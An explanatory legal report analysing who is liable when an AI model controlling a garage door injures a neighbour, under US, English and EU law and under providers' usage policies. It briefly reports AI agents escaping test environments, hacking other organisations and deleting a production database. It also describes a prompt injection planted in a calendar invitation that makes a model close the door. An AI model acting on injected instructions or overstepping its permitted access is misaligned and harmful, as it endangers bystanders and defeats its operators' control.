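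In the garage example, the duty to warn under *DeVries* depends mainly on whether one product "requires" the other. The hosted model and the opener each work without the other, so neither supplier would owe a warning about the other's product. The plugin is useless without the opener, so its author comes closest to meeting the test. Everyone knows that a closing door can hurt people, but the homeowner may not know that an update can reverse the direction in which the door moves.

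Sharkey reads the decision more broadly, as allowing liability for what others add later if the manufacturer had reason to know they would add it. She suggests that the developer of an image generator might have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that people are adapting the software to make abusive images. That may be a sensible direction for the law, but the decision required more than reason to expect the addition. *DeVries* is also a ruling on maritime law, in which courts have traditionally shown special concern for sailors. State courts can choose their own rule for cases on land, and the opinion cites New York and Maryland decisions that took the same middle course and an Oregon decision that relied on foreseeability.

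A warning claim can also fail on causation. The judge in *Garcia* noted that in Florida, a missing warning is not a legal cause of the injury if the person who should have received it already knew the risk. A user who never read the product's existing warnings faces the same objection. The neighbour could not have read a warning before leaning under the door, so the claim would depend on whether a better one would have changed what the homeowner did.

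### When the user alters the equipment

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that the maker of a plastic-moulding machine was not liable for an injury that happened after a customer altered the machine. The maker had fitted a safety gate that kept hands away from the moulds. The customer's factory cut a hole in the gate to suit its way of working, and a 17-year-old operator's hand went through the hole. The court held that a manufacturer must design a product that is safe when it leaves the manufacturer, but does not have to make safety features that nobody can defeat. It applied this rule even though the maker had reason to know what the factory was doing.

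In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), another 17-year-old lost a hand in a commercial meat grinder after somebody had removed its guard. The same court kept the *Robinson* rule for claims about design, but held that the maker might still be liable for failing to warn people not to use the grinder without the guard. It reasoned that designing a machine to resist every kind of tampering may be impossible, but a maker that learns of a common and dangerous alteration can usually warn against it cheaply. The duty to warn is weaker where the danger is obvious or the user already knows about it.

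The two decisions are compatible, but they call for different evidence. Under *Robinson*, the main question is what the user did to the product. The neighbour would also ask, under *Liriano*, what the maker knew about other users who had done the same, so complaint records and forum posts become important. Courts in many other states would also consider foreseeability in the design claim, and might hold a maker liable for an unsafe design if it should have expected people to remove the guard. Likewise, a user's careless misuse doesn't automatically excuse a maker who could have predicted it.

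The plugin changes where the opener's commands come from, but the motor still reverses and the beam still works, so connecting the opener to a model is not much like cutting a hole in a gate. The opener's maker already expects remote commands, because its phone app sends them. The maker would have to show that commands from a model create a new kind of danger, for example because nobody is looking at the door.

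Software also makes it harder to distinguish altering a product from using it. New York later recognised an exception to *Robinson* where the maker had deliberately designed the machine to run without its guard. A platform that provides a switch for turning off confirmations is in a similar position, and would have trouble arguing that an owner who used the switch had altered the product.

### Negligence

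A negligence claim avoids many of these difficulties. The neighbour would not need to show that anything was a product or that anybody sold it, so the volunteer, the nonprofit and the homeowner are all possible defendants. The difficulty is proving that each of them owed the neighbour a duty and failed to take reasonable care.

In *Garcia*, the judge applied a Florida rule under which anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others owes a duty of care if they can control that risk. She found that the mother had adequately alleged both parts by claiming that the defendants knew of the dangers and chose to release the app. The neighbour could make a similar claim against the model provider. After the robot tests of late 2026, a provider would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a model misjudging a physical scene.

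The provider's better defence is that it controls how the model behaves but not whether the model is connected to a door, how heavy the door is or whether anyone has fitted a light and a buzzer. The neighbour would also have to identify something the provider should have done, such as more safety training on physical tasks, and show that it would probably have stopped the door from closing. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne doubts that negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that an AI agent will harm outsiders. Under negligence, a provider that took reasonable care would owe nothing for the injuries that still occurred.

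The claim is also harder to make when someone else's conduct contributed to the harm, because US law does not generally require a business to stop third parties from hurting someone. OpenAI relies on a version of this rule in one of the Florida State University suits. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its argument that it could not have discovered the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The argument is less useful in variant (a), where the homeowner meant no harm and the provider's own model chose the wrong action.

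It would be more useful in variant (d), where a stranger planted the instruction in a calendar invitation. An outsider's deliberate wrong often breaks the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and the injury, but usually not if the outsider's act is the danger that made the earlier conduct careless. Researchers demonstrated this attack with calendar invitations in August 2025, so a provider or platform that had taken no precautions against it would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

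The neighbour might also claim that a supplier knowingly helped someone else do wrong. This claim requires actual knowledge, not just carelessness. It also requires substantial help, and routine services open to everyone do not normally qualify. In *Garcia*, the court allowed such a claim against Google because the mother alleged that Google knew internally of the dangers and provided computing services tailored to the app company's needs. An ordinary account for a hosted model is much closer to a routine service.

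### Can a company blame the AI?

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 creates no new liability, and the injured person still has to prove the whole claim. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was at fault. In variant (a), the provider could not defend itself by saying that the model had made its own decision, but it could argue that the homeowner should have used a script. The law also applies to users, so the homeowner could not avoid liability by blaming the model either.

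At the federal level, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), similarly said in September that he would resist treating AI tools as if they were people. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports his remarks and notes that no statute, rule or court decision yet supports this position. Brinsa's example is a coding agent that deleted a small company's production database in about nine seconds. The company had given the agent written safety rules but had also left within its reach a password-like token that allowed the deletion. The homeowner in variant (a) made the same mistake by writing a rule for the model while leaving it able to close the door directly.

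Lawsuits over agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions through other software, multiplied in the second half of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure who would be.

By October, lawyers and regulators had begun to take action against AI companies. *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, relays a New York Times account of these actions. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI over a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had safeguards approved by an outside body. The FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others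 for possible harm to consumers, and California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI.

The legal experts in that account expected foreseeability to be the main test. A company that knew of a risk and did too little about it would be vulnerable, but negligence would be harder to show if even the developer did not expect the behaviour that caused the harm. In chatbot cases, AI companies have argued that the Constitution protects a model's answers as speech, and have invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms. According to the same account, it is unclear how either defence applies when a system acts instead of answering. In *Garcia*, the judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and a command to a motor seems less like speech than a conversation does.

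The hacking cases are an imperfect guide to the garage case because a company testing its own agent chooses the task, the tools and the limits on access, whereas the homeowner chose most of these in the garage. The chatbot cases differ from the garage case because the alleged harm came through what a person read. There is no well-known ruling either way on a hosted model driving an actuator, though a trial court could have decided such a case, or the parties could have settled it, without attracting attention.

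### English law

English law deals with many of the same questions through negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a draft statement of existing law on liability for AI harms and took comments until 13 February 2026. The draft, summarised in Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, does not bind the courts. An AI system has no legal personality, so only people and organisations can be liable for what it does. Contracts will often settle who bears a financial loss, but someone without a contract can still rely on a duty of care. The draft identifies AI that directly controls machines as the most obvious source of physical harm. The taskforce expects that a claimant will usually have to prove negligence, and may need expert evidence to show why a model produced a particular output.

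The main exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for injuries from defective products. It is unclear how the Act applies to software and other IT systems, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has been reviewing it. The Act has a defence for people who supply a product outside any business and without seeking profit, so the volunteer would probably escape strict liability in England as well as in the United States, but the opener's maker clearly would not.

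### Three versions of the accident

In variant (a), where the model ignores the motion sensor, the neighbour has a plausible but untested product claim against the model provider. A court would first have to treat the hosted model as a product, then decide whether the mistake was a defect or one of the errors that any useful model occasionally makes. According to Sharkey, most US courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits. The neighbour's experts could send the same message hundreds of times to this model and to competing models. If this model ignored the sensor far more often than the others, the neighbour would have good evidence that a safer design was possible. A single failure in a thousand attempts would be much less persuasive.

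A negligence claim against the provider would use much the same evidence. The neighbour would argue against the platform that its developers knew not to trust a model completely and still let one close a door without a programmed check. The developers could answer that the homeowner had to give the model access to the door first, and that scripts were available. The homeowner is the easiest defendant to reach. Writing a rule was a sensible precaution, but a jury might think a careful person would have looked into the garage before asking a fallible system to shut a heavy door.

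Variant (b) has the clearest defect and perhaps the least satisfying result. According to the log, the model sent a command to open the door, and the plugin made it close. The model provider has a strong defence, because its component worked. The opener followed the instruction it received, so section 5 also favours its maker, unless the neighbour can show that an opener without a warning light or buzzer is defective in itself. The plugin is defective by any standard, but its author is a volunteer who sold nothing, so strict liability probably fails. The neighbour would then have to prove that it was careless to publish the update without trying it on a door. That shouldn't be difficult, but collecting the money may be. The homeowner is hard to blame, having tried to move the door out of the neighbour's way. That leaves a claim against the platform for distributing the plugin, which depends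 on the rules for marketplaces and on how much checking the platform had undertaken to do.

In variant (c), the homeowner was almost certainly negligent in moving the obstruction sensor to a shelf. The model and the plugin both worked properly, so there is little basis for a claim against either supplier. In New York, the opener's maker would rely on *Robinson*, and a court would probably reject a design claim. A warning claim under *Liriano* is possible but weak, because someone who mounts the two halves of a safety sensor face to face knows that this defeats it.

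The neighbour's better argument against the maker is that the opener was faulty before the homeowner altered it, because low sunlight kept stopping the door for no reason. In a state that holds makers responsible for alterations they should have expected, the neighbour could argue that the maker should have expected people to bypass a sensor with this fault. The claim could then depend on the maker's records of complaints about sunlight.

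## Who is liable under the European Union's new product rules?

In the United States, the neighbour would first have to persuade a court that a hosted model is a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles that question in the European Union by making manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems. It replaces a product liability law from 1985, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. The directive exempts most volunteers, which may include the one who wrote the plugin that controls the garage door.

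### Dates, countries and harms

The new rules cover products that a business first supplies in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which would have left products first supplied on 9 December under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so a garage door opener bought in 2022 is covered by the old rules even if the model controlling it is released in 2027 and covered by the new ones. A hosted model that launched before the new rules applied and has changed since is harder to date. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) suggests that any "substantial modification or update" may bring an older product under the new rules. The directive's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that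 guide courts but do not bind them, are narrower and count an update as a new supply only if it changes the product substantially.

A directive does not bind manufacturers directly, so each of the 27 member states has to write it into national law. According to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by September. Twelve other states had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but that Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, the neighbour would have to sue under existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

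Any injured person can claim compensation, even if they did not buy the product. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that the owner does not use for work. The neighbour could recover medical bills, lost wages and the value of a phone smashed in the fall. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, damage to property used only for work, and purely financial losses. The neighbour would have three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who was liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product was first supplied.

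### Software, components and services

The directive defines products to include software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. OpenAI could not avoid strict liability in an EU court by calling ChatGPT a "software based service", the description it has used in California.

Information is still not a product. The recitals exclude the content of e-books and "the mere source code of software", so a mushroom guide would remain outside the rules. The source code exclusion seems a weak defence for a plugin author who publishes code in an online repository once a homeowner's computer is running it, because the recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Design files that control a machine, such as a 3D printer, count as products if somebody supplies them commercially.

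A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. A court has to consider how people can be expected to use the product, whether it can learn after release, and what other products people are likely to connect to it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

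A better product on the market does not by itself prove a defect. A comparison with rival models would be useful evidence, as in a US court, but the neighbour would still have to show that the public was entitled to expect more from this model. Later claimants may benefit from a different rule, which allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. That rule suits physical goods best, but it could be very useful in claims over a hosted model that millions of customers share.

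The directive also covers components, which are parts integrated into a product or connected with it. A component can be a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions. One example in the recitals is a voice assistant that lets people control products by speaking.

If a manufacturer builds a defective component into its product, an injured person can claim against both the manufacturer and the component's maker. If someone else adds the component without the manufacturer's involvement, the injured person can still claim against the component's maker, provided the component is a product in its own right. A hosted model offered to the public is such a product, so a hobbyist connecting it to the door does not release its provider from liability for a defect in the model.

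### Within the manufacturer's control

The liability of the opener's maker depends on "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it did not make if the connection was within its control, meaning that it connected or supplied the component itself, or authorised or consented to someone else doing so.

The difficult part is deciding whether a manufacturer has consented to a connection. A manufacturer has control if it agrees to let another company supply updates for its appliance, or if it presents somebody else's component as part of its own product. The recitals also give the example of a television maker that advertises a video app, which the buyer must download from a third party's website. The television maker is liable for defects in the app, alongside the app's manufacturer. Under recital 18, however, a manufacturer does not consent "merely by providing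 for the technical possibility" of a connection, by recommending certain brands or by failing to prohibit a connection.

These examples suggest the following answers for a volunteer's garage-door plugin.

| What the opener's maker does | Is the plugin within its control? |
|---|---|
| Knows about the plugin and does not block it | No |
| Publishes an interface that any software can use | Probably not |
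| Recommends Home Assistant in general | Probably not |
| Approves this plugin or helps to distribute its updates | Probably |
| Advertises the plugin as a feature of the opener | Yes |

The maker in the garage example has not approved the plugin and may not know it exists. The plugin is therefore outside the maker's control, and the maker is not liable for the plugin's errors. If the maker had named the plugin on the opener's box, the maker would be strictly liable for the same errors, even though a volunteer had written all the code.

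This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid working with volunteers. A manufacturer that tests and endorses a plugin probably makes its customers safer, but it also takes on liability it could have avoided by ignoring the plugin.

However, the maker cannot use the control test to excuse defects in the opener itself. Because a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other connected products, the maker must expect some customers to operate the door through a smart-home system. The neighbour could argue that an opener is defective if it closes the door on a remote command without a warning light or buzzer. This claim concerns the maker's own design, so it does not matter who wrote the plugin.

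A manufacturer also keeps control of its own product for as long as it can supply software updates. If the opener's maker can update the opener through the phone app, the maker remains liable for a fault that one of its updates introduces years after the sale. This ability does not give the maker control over the plugin.

### Free software and the businesses that use it

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. To qualify, the software's licence must let anyone use, study, change and redistribute it. According to the recitals, contributing code or publishing it in an open repository does not put it on the market unless the person does so as part of a commercial activity. The volunteer who wrote the garage-door plugin as a hobby is therefore exempt, however serious the bug.

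The exemption ends if the author charges for the software. It also ends if the author requires users to supply personal data in exchange and uses that data for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free plugin that collected household routines for an advertiser would lose its exemption.

Donations are less clear because the directive does not mention them. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, addresses them in its recitals. Under these, accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not a commercial activity, but accepting donations that exceed the software's costs can be a sign of one. A court might well take the same approach to product liability.

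A company does not qualify for the exemption just by charging nothing, because free supply can still be commercial. Januschewsky, who runs a small business and writes software, does not expect a free tool on a company's website to qualify, but is not certain. A free plugin from the opener's maker probably wouldn't qualify either, so the maker would be strictly liable for it, as it probably would be in the United States.

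A business that builds free software into a product is liable for any defect in that software, while the volunteer who wrote it remains exempt. If Nabu Casa sold the homeowner a computer with Home Assistant installed, it is probably liable for defects in Home Assistant, even though a nonprofit owns the code. A free download involves no such sale, and software from nonprofits generally counts as non-commercial under the recitals.

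The neighbour could again argue that the free copy promotes Nabu Casa's paid services. The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals partly support this, since they treat a platform through which a manufacturer sells other services as a sign of commercial activity. But the foundation and the company are separate organisations, and a court would have to decide how closely the free software and the paid services are linked.

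### Altering a product

A person who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. National or EU safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they don't, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

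Connecting an opener to a hosted model might meet the second test, because the door can now close when nobody is watching it. The first test is harder to meet, because the door still only opens and closes, and its maker already expected remote commands from the phone app.

Even a substantial modification would not make this homeowner strictly liable. The rule applies only to someone who then supplies the modified product or puts it into service, and the directive limits both terms to commercial activity. A person who neither sells the product nor uses it commercially has a complete defence, even though the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes people who make products for their own use.

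A professional installer who built the same system for a customer would not have this defence. A landlord who fitted it in a block of rented garages might not either, because renting out garages is a business. The homeowner can still be liable for negligence under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

### Suppliers outside the EU and online marketplaces

Many makers of smart-home equipment have no office in the EU, and a judgment against a company on another continent may be hard to enforce. The neighbour can instead claim against the importer or the manufacturer's appointed representative in the EU. If neither exists, a company that stores and dispatches the product may be liable.

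A shop or other distributor is liable only as a fallback. If nobody can identify a manufacturer, importer or other responsible business in the EU, the injured person can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month. Denmark's draft law would go further by also making distributors liable unless they proved that they had not been at fault, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

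The same one-month rule applies to online marketplaces, but only if they let consumers buy from traders and present a product so that an average consumer would think it came from the marketplace or a trader under its control. This might help someone hurt by a cheap opener that a large shopping site sold without naming the seller.

The rule is unlikely to make the platform liable for the plugin. Home Assistant's Marketplace is a plugin registry, a public catalogue from which users install plugins. A volunteer who gives a plugin away is not a trader, and the notice that users must accept makes it hard to argue that the plugin appeared to come from the platform. A registry that sold plugins under its own brand would find it much harder to avoid liability.

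### Disclosure and proof

The neighbour still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link. This could be very difficult without technical records, so the directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the evidence in an easily understandable form, and the recitals allow it to require new documents that organise existing records. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets.

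The most important record in the garage case is the homeowner's log, but the directive's disclosure rule may not cover it. The rule applies to claimants and defendants in a product liability case, while national law governs evidence held by third parties. If the neighbour sues only the model provider, a court might order the provider to disclose its test results and any stored messages, but it might need a separate rule of national law to obtain the log. The neighbour may get the log more easily by also suing the homeowner for negligence.

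National procedures will differ. Freeman and colleagues describe a Danish draft that expressly allows courts to order a party to compile new documents, while Finland's proposal would let courts order only how a party presents existing evidence.

A court must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant does not disclose the evidence it was required to disclose.
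- The product breaches a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury.

Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect. For example, if a door opener fails to reverse when the door hits someone, the injured person should not need an engineer to explain how the failure caused the injury.

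Another presumption could be especially useful against model providers. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely but still faces excessive technical difficulty in proving them after disclosure. The directive's recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

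A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence, such as repeated tests in which the model almost always responded correctly to the sensor. The neighbour would reply that even a low failure rate is unacceptable for a model that can move a heavy door.

The meaning of "excessive" may vary between countries. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland's and Sweden's proposals omitted the word, which would arguably make the presumption easier for claimants to use. They question whether the directive permits this, since it generally bars states from adopting stricter or weaker rules. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that German courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

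### Defences

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its control. Under the directive, it cannot use this defence where software within its control, or a missing safety update, caused the defect. The defence is therefore of little use to a model provider, which keeps control of the model and can change it at any time.

The "development risk" defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The relevant question is whether a provider could have discovered the weakness, even if it could not have predicted one strange response. The robot tests published in late 2026 showed that models often overlook physical dangers. Lanphear and colleagues found that most national drafts kept this defence, but Finland plans to continue excluding it.

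A component's maker has another defence if the finished product is dangerous because of its overall design or the product manufacturer's instructions. This defence suits a company that supplies a motor to a door manufacturer, but it is less useful to a model provider in the garage example, where no manufacturer designed the combination.

Someone else's carelessness or malice does not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the injured person. In variant (a), the provider could not pay less by arguing that the homeowner should have used a script. A court can reduce the award if the injured person was at fault, so a supplier might argue that the neighbour should not have leaned under a raised door. If several suppliers are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, and their contracts cannot limit what they owe the neighbour.

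### How safety rules affect a claim

A breach of a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that the product is defective, so laws that do not themselves provide compensation can still decide a product liability case. The rule must protect against the type of injury that occurred, so a missing energy-use label would not help someone hit by a garage door establish the presumption.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), a recent amendment postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for eight listed areas of use. These include employment, education and law enforcement, but not household appliances. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of certain regulated products, but a general-purpose model is unlikely to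 qualify if its provider never marketed it for that purpose.

The act also assigns duties along the supply chain. A provider of a general-purpose model must give technical information to companies that build AI systems on it. A business that makes an AI system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the duties of its provider. Somebody who uses AI for purely personal purposes does not have the duties of a "deployer", the act's term for an organisation or professional that uses an AI system. The homeowner therefore does not breach the act by connecting a model to the garage door, and the act adds little to the neighbour's claim for now.

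The **Cyber Resilience Act** sets security requirements for devices and software, which could matter if an attacker moves the door. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. The act applies directly, but member states still need to organise enforcement. The German parliament scheduled a vote on its implementing law for 15 October, according to *Bundestag stimmt über Gesetzentwurf zur Cybersicherheit ab* (Balling, 2026).

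The act places lighter duties on open-source "stewards", organisations that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use. The Open Home Foundation may qualify as one. A steward must have a security policy, handle vulnerabilities properly and cooperate with the authorities, but it cannot be fined under the act. These duties do not make a steward a manufacturer under the product liability directive. If the platform is exempt as free software, a breach of the steward rules could support only a negligence claim under national law.

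The **Machinery Regulation**, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, may be the most useful of the three to the neighbour, because motorised garage doors count as machinery. Manufacturers will have to design machines so that connecting another device, including a remote one, does not lead to a hazardous situation. If an opener supplied after that date breaches this requirement, a court should presume it defective, even if the maker never consented to the plugin. The maker could argue that a connection is not hazardous in itself if the opener still reverses the door on contact.

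A person who builds a machine and uses it at home can count as its manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation, which does not limit the term to businesses. But a non-professional who substantially modifies a machine for personal use does not take on a manufacturer's duties. The homeowner, who connected a factory-made opener to a model, has at most substantially modified a machine. Someone who built an opener from a motor and spare parts could count as its manufacturer. Neither would be strictly liable to the neighbour under the product liability directive, because neither supplied anything commercially, but a court could treat a breach of the safety rules as evidence of negligence.

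### The garage door under EU law

Suppose the accident happens in Germany in 2027, the opener and the model are both new enough for the directive to cover them, and the homeowner downloaded the platform for free.

In variant (a), where the model ignores the motion sensor, the neighbour has a serious claim against the model provider, because the hosted model is a product and the provider supplies it commercially. They would mainly dispute whether the model was defective. The provider would argue that everyone knows models make occasional mistakes, and that its documentation warns against relying on them for safety. The neighbour would argue that the public is entitled to expect a model sold with the ability to control devices to follow a clear safety instruction. A court might even call the response an obvious malfunction, though this is far more open to argument than the recitals' example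 of an exploding glass bottle.

The neighbour has a weaker claim against the opener's maker. The maker does not control the model or the plugin, so the neighbour would have to show that the opener itself should have given a warning before closing. The platform may have a design defect because it lacks a programmed check for people, but its developers are probably exempt because they supply free software through a nonprofit. The model provider is therefore the most likely to be strictly liable. The homeowner could be liable only for negligence.

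In variant (d), the provider can be liable for a defective model even though a stranger sent the malicious calendar invitation. The recitals expressly cover attackers who exploit a product's security weakness, and the development risk defence would probably fail because researchers had already demonstrated this kind of attack. The neighbour would still have to show that the model was less resistant to such attacks than the public was entitled to expect. No model is completely immune, and a provider that had tested thoroughly and added strong defences would have a reasonable argument that the model met that standard.

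The provider might also blame the platform for offering the door tool while the model was reading text from outside the home. If the model was defective as well, that argument would not reduce the neighbour's award. If only the platform's choice of tools was at fault, the neighbour's product claim would fail, because the model would not be defective and the platform would be exempt. The outcome may therefore depend largely on whether a court blames the model or the software around it. A company that ran both the model and the assistant, as Google does, could not benefit from that distinction.

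The neighbour is worst off in variant (b), where nobody is strictly liable unless the opener itself is defective. The plugin is clearly defective, but the volunteer and the free platform are both exempt. The rule on marketplaces does not apply to a free plugin from a hobbyist. As in the United States, the model provider and the opener's maker can argue that their own parts worked, and the plugin was outside the maker's control.

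The result could change if the homeowner had bought the platform on a computer from Nabu Casa. The neighbour would argue that the company consented to the plugin because its product came with a built-in catalogue of plugins. Nabu Casa would reply that the catalogue only made the connection possible, and that the notice told users the plugin was not part of the product. The recitals partly support both arguments. A catalogue does more than leave a connection technically possible, but the television maker advertised the video app as part of its product, while the notice said the opposite about the plugin.

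Without strict liability, the neighbour would have to prove that the volunteer, the homeowner or somebody else was negligent under national law. The directive's disclosure rules and presumptions do not apply to such a claim. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new AI liability rules, while centre-right members oppose more regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Member states may, but need not, set up compensation schemes for people who cannot recover damages from anyone under the product liability directive.

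## What do model providers' terms say about physical control?

The neighbour's negligence claim would depend on which precautions the homeowner and the suppliers should have taken. Some model providers now write such precautions into their usage policies, the part of their terms that says how customers may use a model. Of the four providers compared here, Anthropic has the most detailed rules on physical equipment. OpenAI, Google and Meta have shorter rules that are harder to apply to a garage door.

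### Anthropic's conditions

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people who use Claude through another company's product, so a homeowner who uses Claude only through Home Assistant has to follow it too.

Anthropic bans customers from using Claude to operate weapons, to mount them on drones, vehicles or other unmanned platforms, or to help disrupt critical infrastructure such as power grids. It allows other dangerous equipment on certain conditions, which apply when the hardware can perform any of six "High-risk Physical Actions" and acts on Claude's output without human approval. The table gives a household example of each action.

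| Action | What it covers | Example at home |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through shared space | Steering a vehicle, drone or mobile robot where people may be present | A robot lawnmower |
| Applying force that could injure | Arms, lifts, doors, gates and other machinery that can strike, crush or pinch someone | A garage door |
| Controlling hazardous energy or materials | Heat, flame, pressure, high voltage, lasers or chemicals at levels that can injure | A pottery kiln |
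| Acting on the human body | Giving or adjusting a drug, fluid or dose of energy, or moving instruments inside the body | An insulin pump |
| Controlling safety systems | Alarms, emergency shutoffs, ventilation, and locks that could confine someone | A lock on the only exit |
| Running industrial processes | Equipment whose failure could hurt workers or the public, even indirectly through contaminated food | A bottling line in a home food business |

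Anyone who connects Claude to such equipment must meet these conditions:

- A qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment working and stop it at any time.
- The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes, or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services.
- The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce any limits that keep it within safe bounds, such as limits on speed, force, temperature or operating area.

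Anthropic gives no figures for the independent safety limits in the last condition, so customers have to work out how fast or how hard a machine may move. They must also obey the laws on machinery, vehicles and medical devices, which the policy does not replace. Anthropic adds that customers should consider what could go wrong, whom it could hurt and how much control they keep over the model, including the risk of prompt injection.

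Anthropic requires a person who can step in, but doesn't require that person to approve every movement. Its research supports this approach, at least for software. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let the agent work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they were still paying attention. The researchers concluded that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. They also noted that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. Physical devices can be harder to supervise, since a person watching a garage door has only a few seconds to react.

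The rule on lost connections suits a robot that needs a steady stream of commands, since it should not keep moving when the commands stop. It suits a garage door less well, because the opener completes the movement after a single command, and an internet failure halfway through would not stop it. A closed door may be a safe state, but the neighbour is in the door's path as it closes. Taken literally, the rule would require extra equipment to stop the door whenever the connection drops. The rule also matters when Anthropic suspends an account, because the customer's machine then loses its model without warning.

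### Is a garage door exempt?

Anthropic exempts consumer and household devices that operate within the manufacturer's built-in safety limits, but only if the "worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience". A lamp qualifies, as does a thermostat in most homes. A garage door can break bones, so it doesn't qualify even if the opener reverses on contact and serious injuries are rare. In variant (c), the door also operates outside the manufacturer's limits, because the homeowner has put the obstruction sensor on a shelf.

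The homeowner has a better argument about the words "without human approval", which Anthropic does not define. If a spoken request counts as approval, the conditions would not apply in variant (c), because the homeowner asked for the door to close. They would clearly apply in variant (d), where the command came from a stranger's calendar invitation. Variant (a) is harder to classify because the homeowner asked the assistant to close up for the night, but had also told it to leave the door open while the sensor detected someone.

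This reading would oddly exempt the homeowner from the conditions in the variant where they behaved worst. If any request counted as approval, the separate exemption for commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out would also rarely be needed. Approval therefore probably means agreeing to the particular command the model has produced, in which case the conditions apply in all four variants.

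A homeowner in another room would then be in breach, unless they could see the door on a camera and stop it with a button. Whether the homeowner is "qualified" is less clear. For advice and decisions, Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with relevant training or experience, plus a licence if the law requires one, but it gives no separate definition for machines. Years of using the door might be enough experience to qualify.

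A confirmation prompt could exempt the door from all the conditions, if "human approval" includes approval by someone without special qualifications. But a homeowner who confirms from the sofa still can't see the garage, so a prompt that stops the stranger's command in variant (d) might not protect the neighbour in variant (a).

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of prohibited uses of agents, such as spam, surveillance and hacking, but as of July 2026 none involved household or workshop equipment. Anthropic still requires users to ensure that their agents' actions through connected systems comply with the policy. Its consumer terms also make users responsible for all actions that Anthropic's services take for them, though how this affects someone who never accepted the terms is a separate question.

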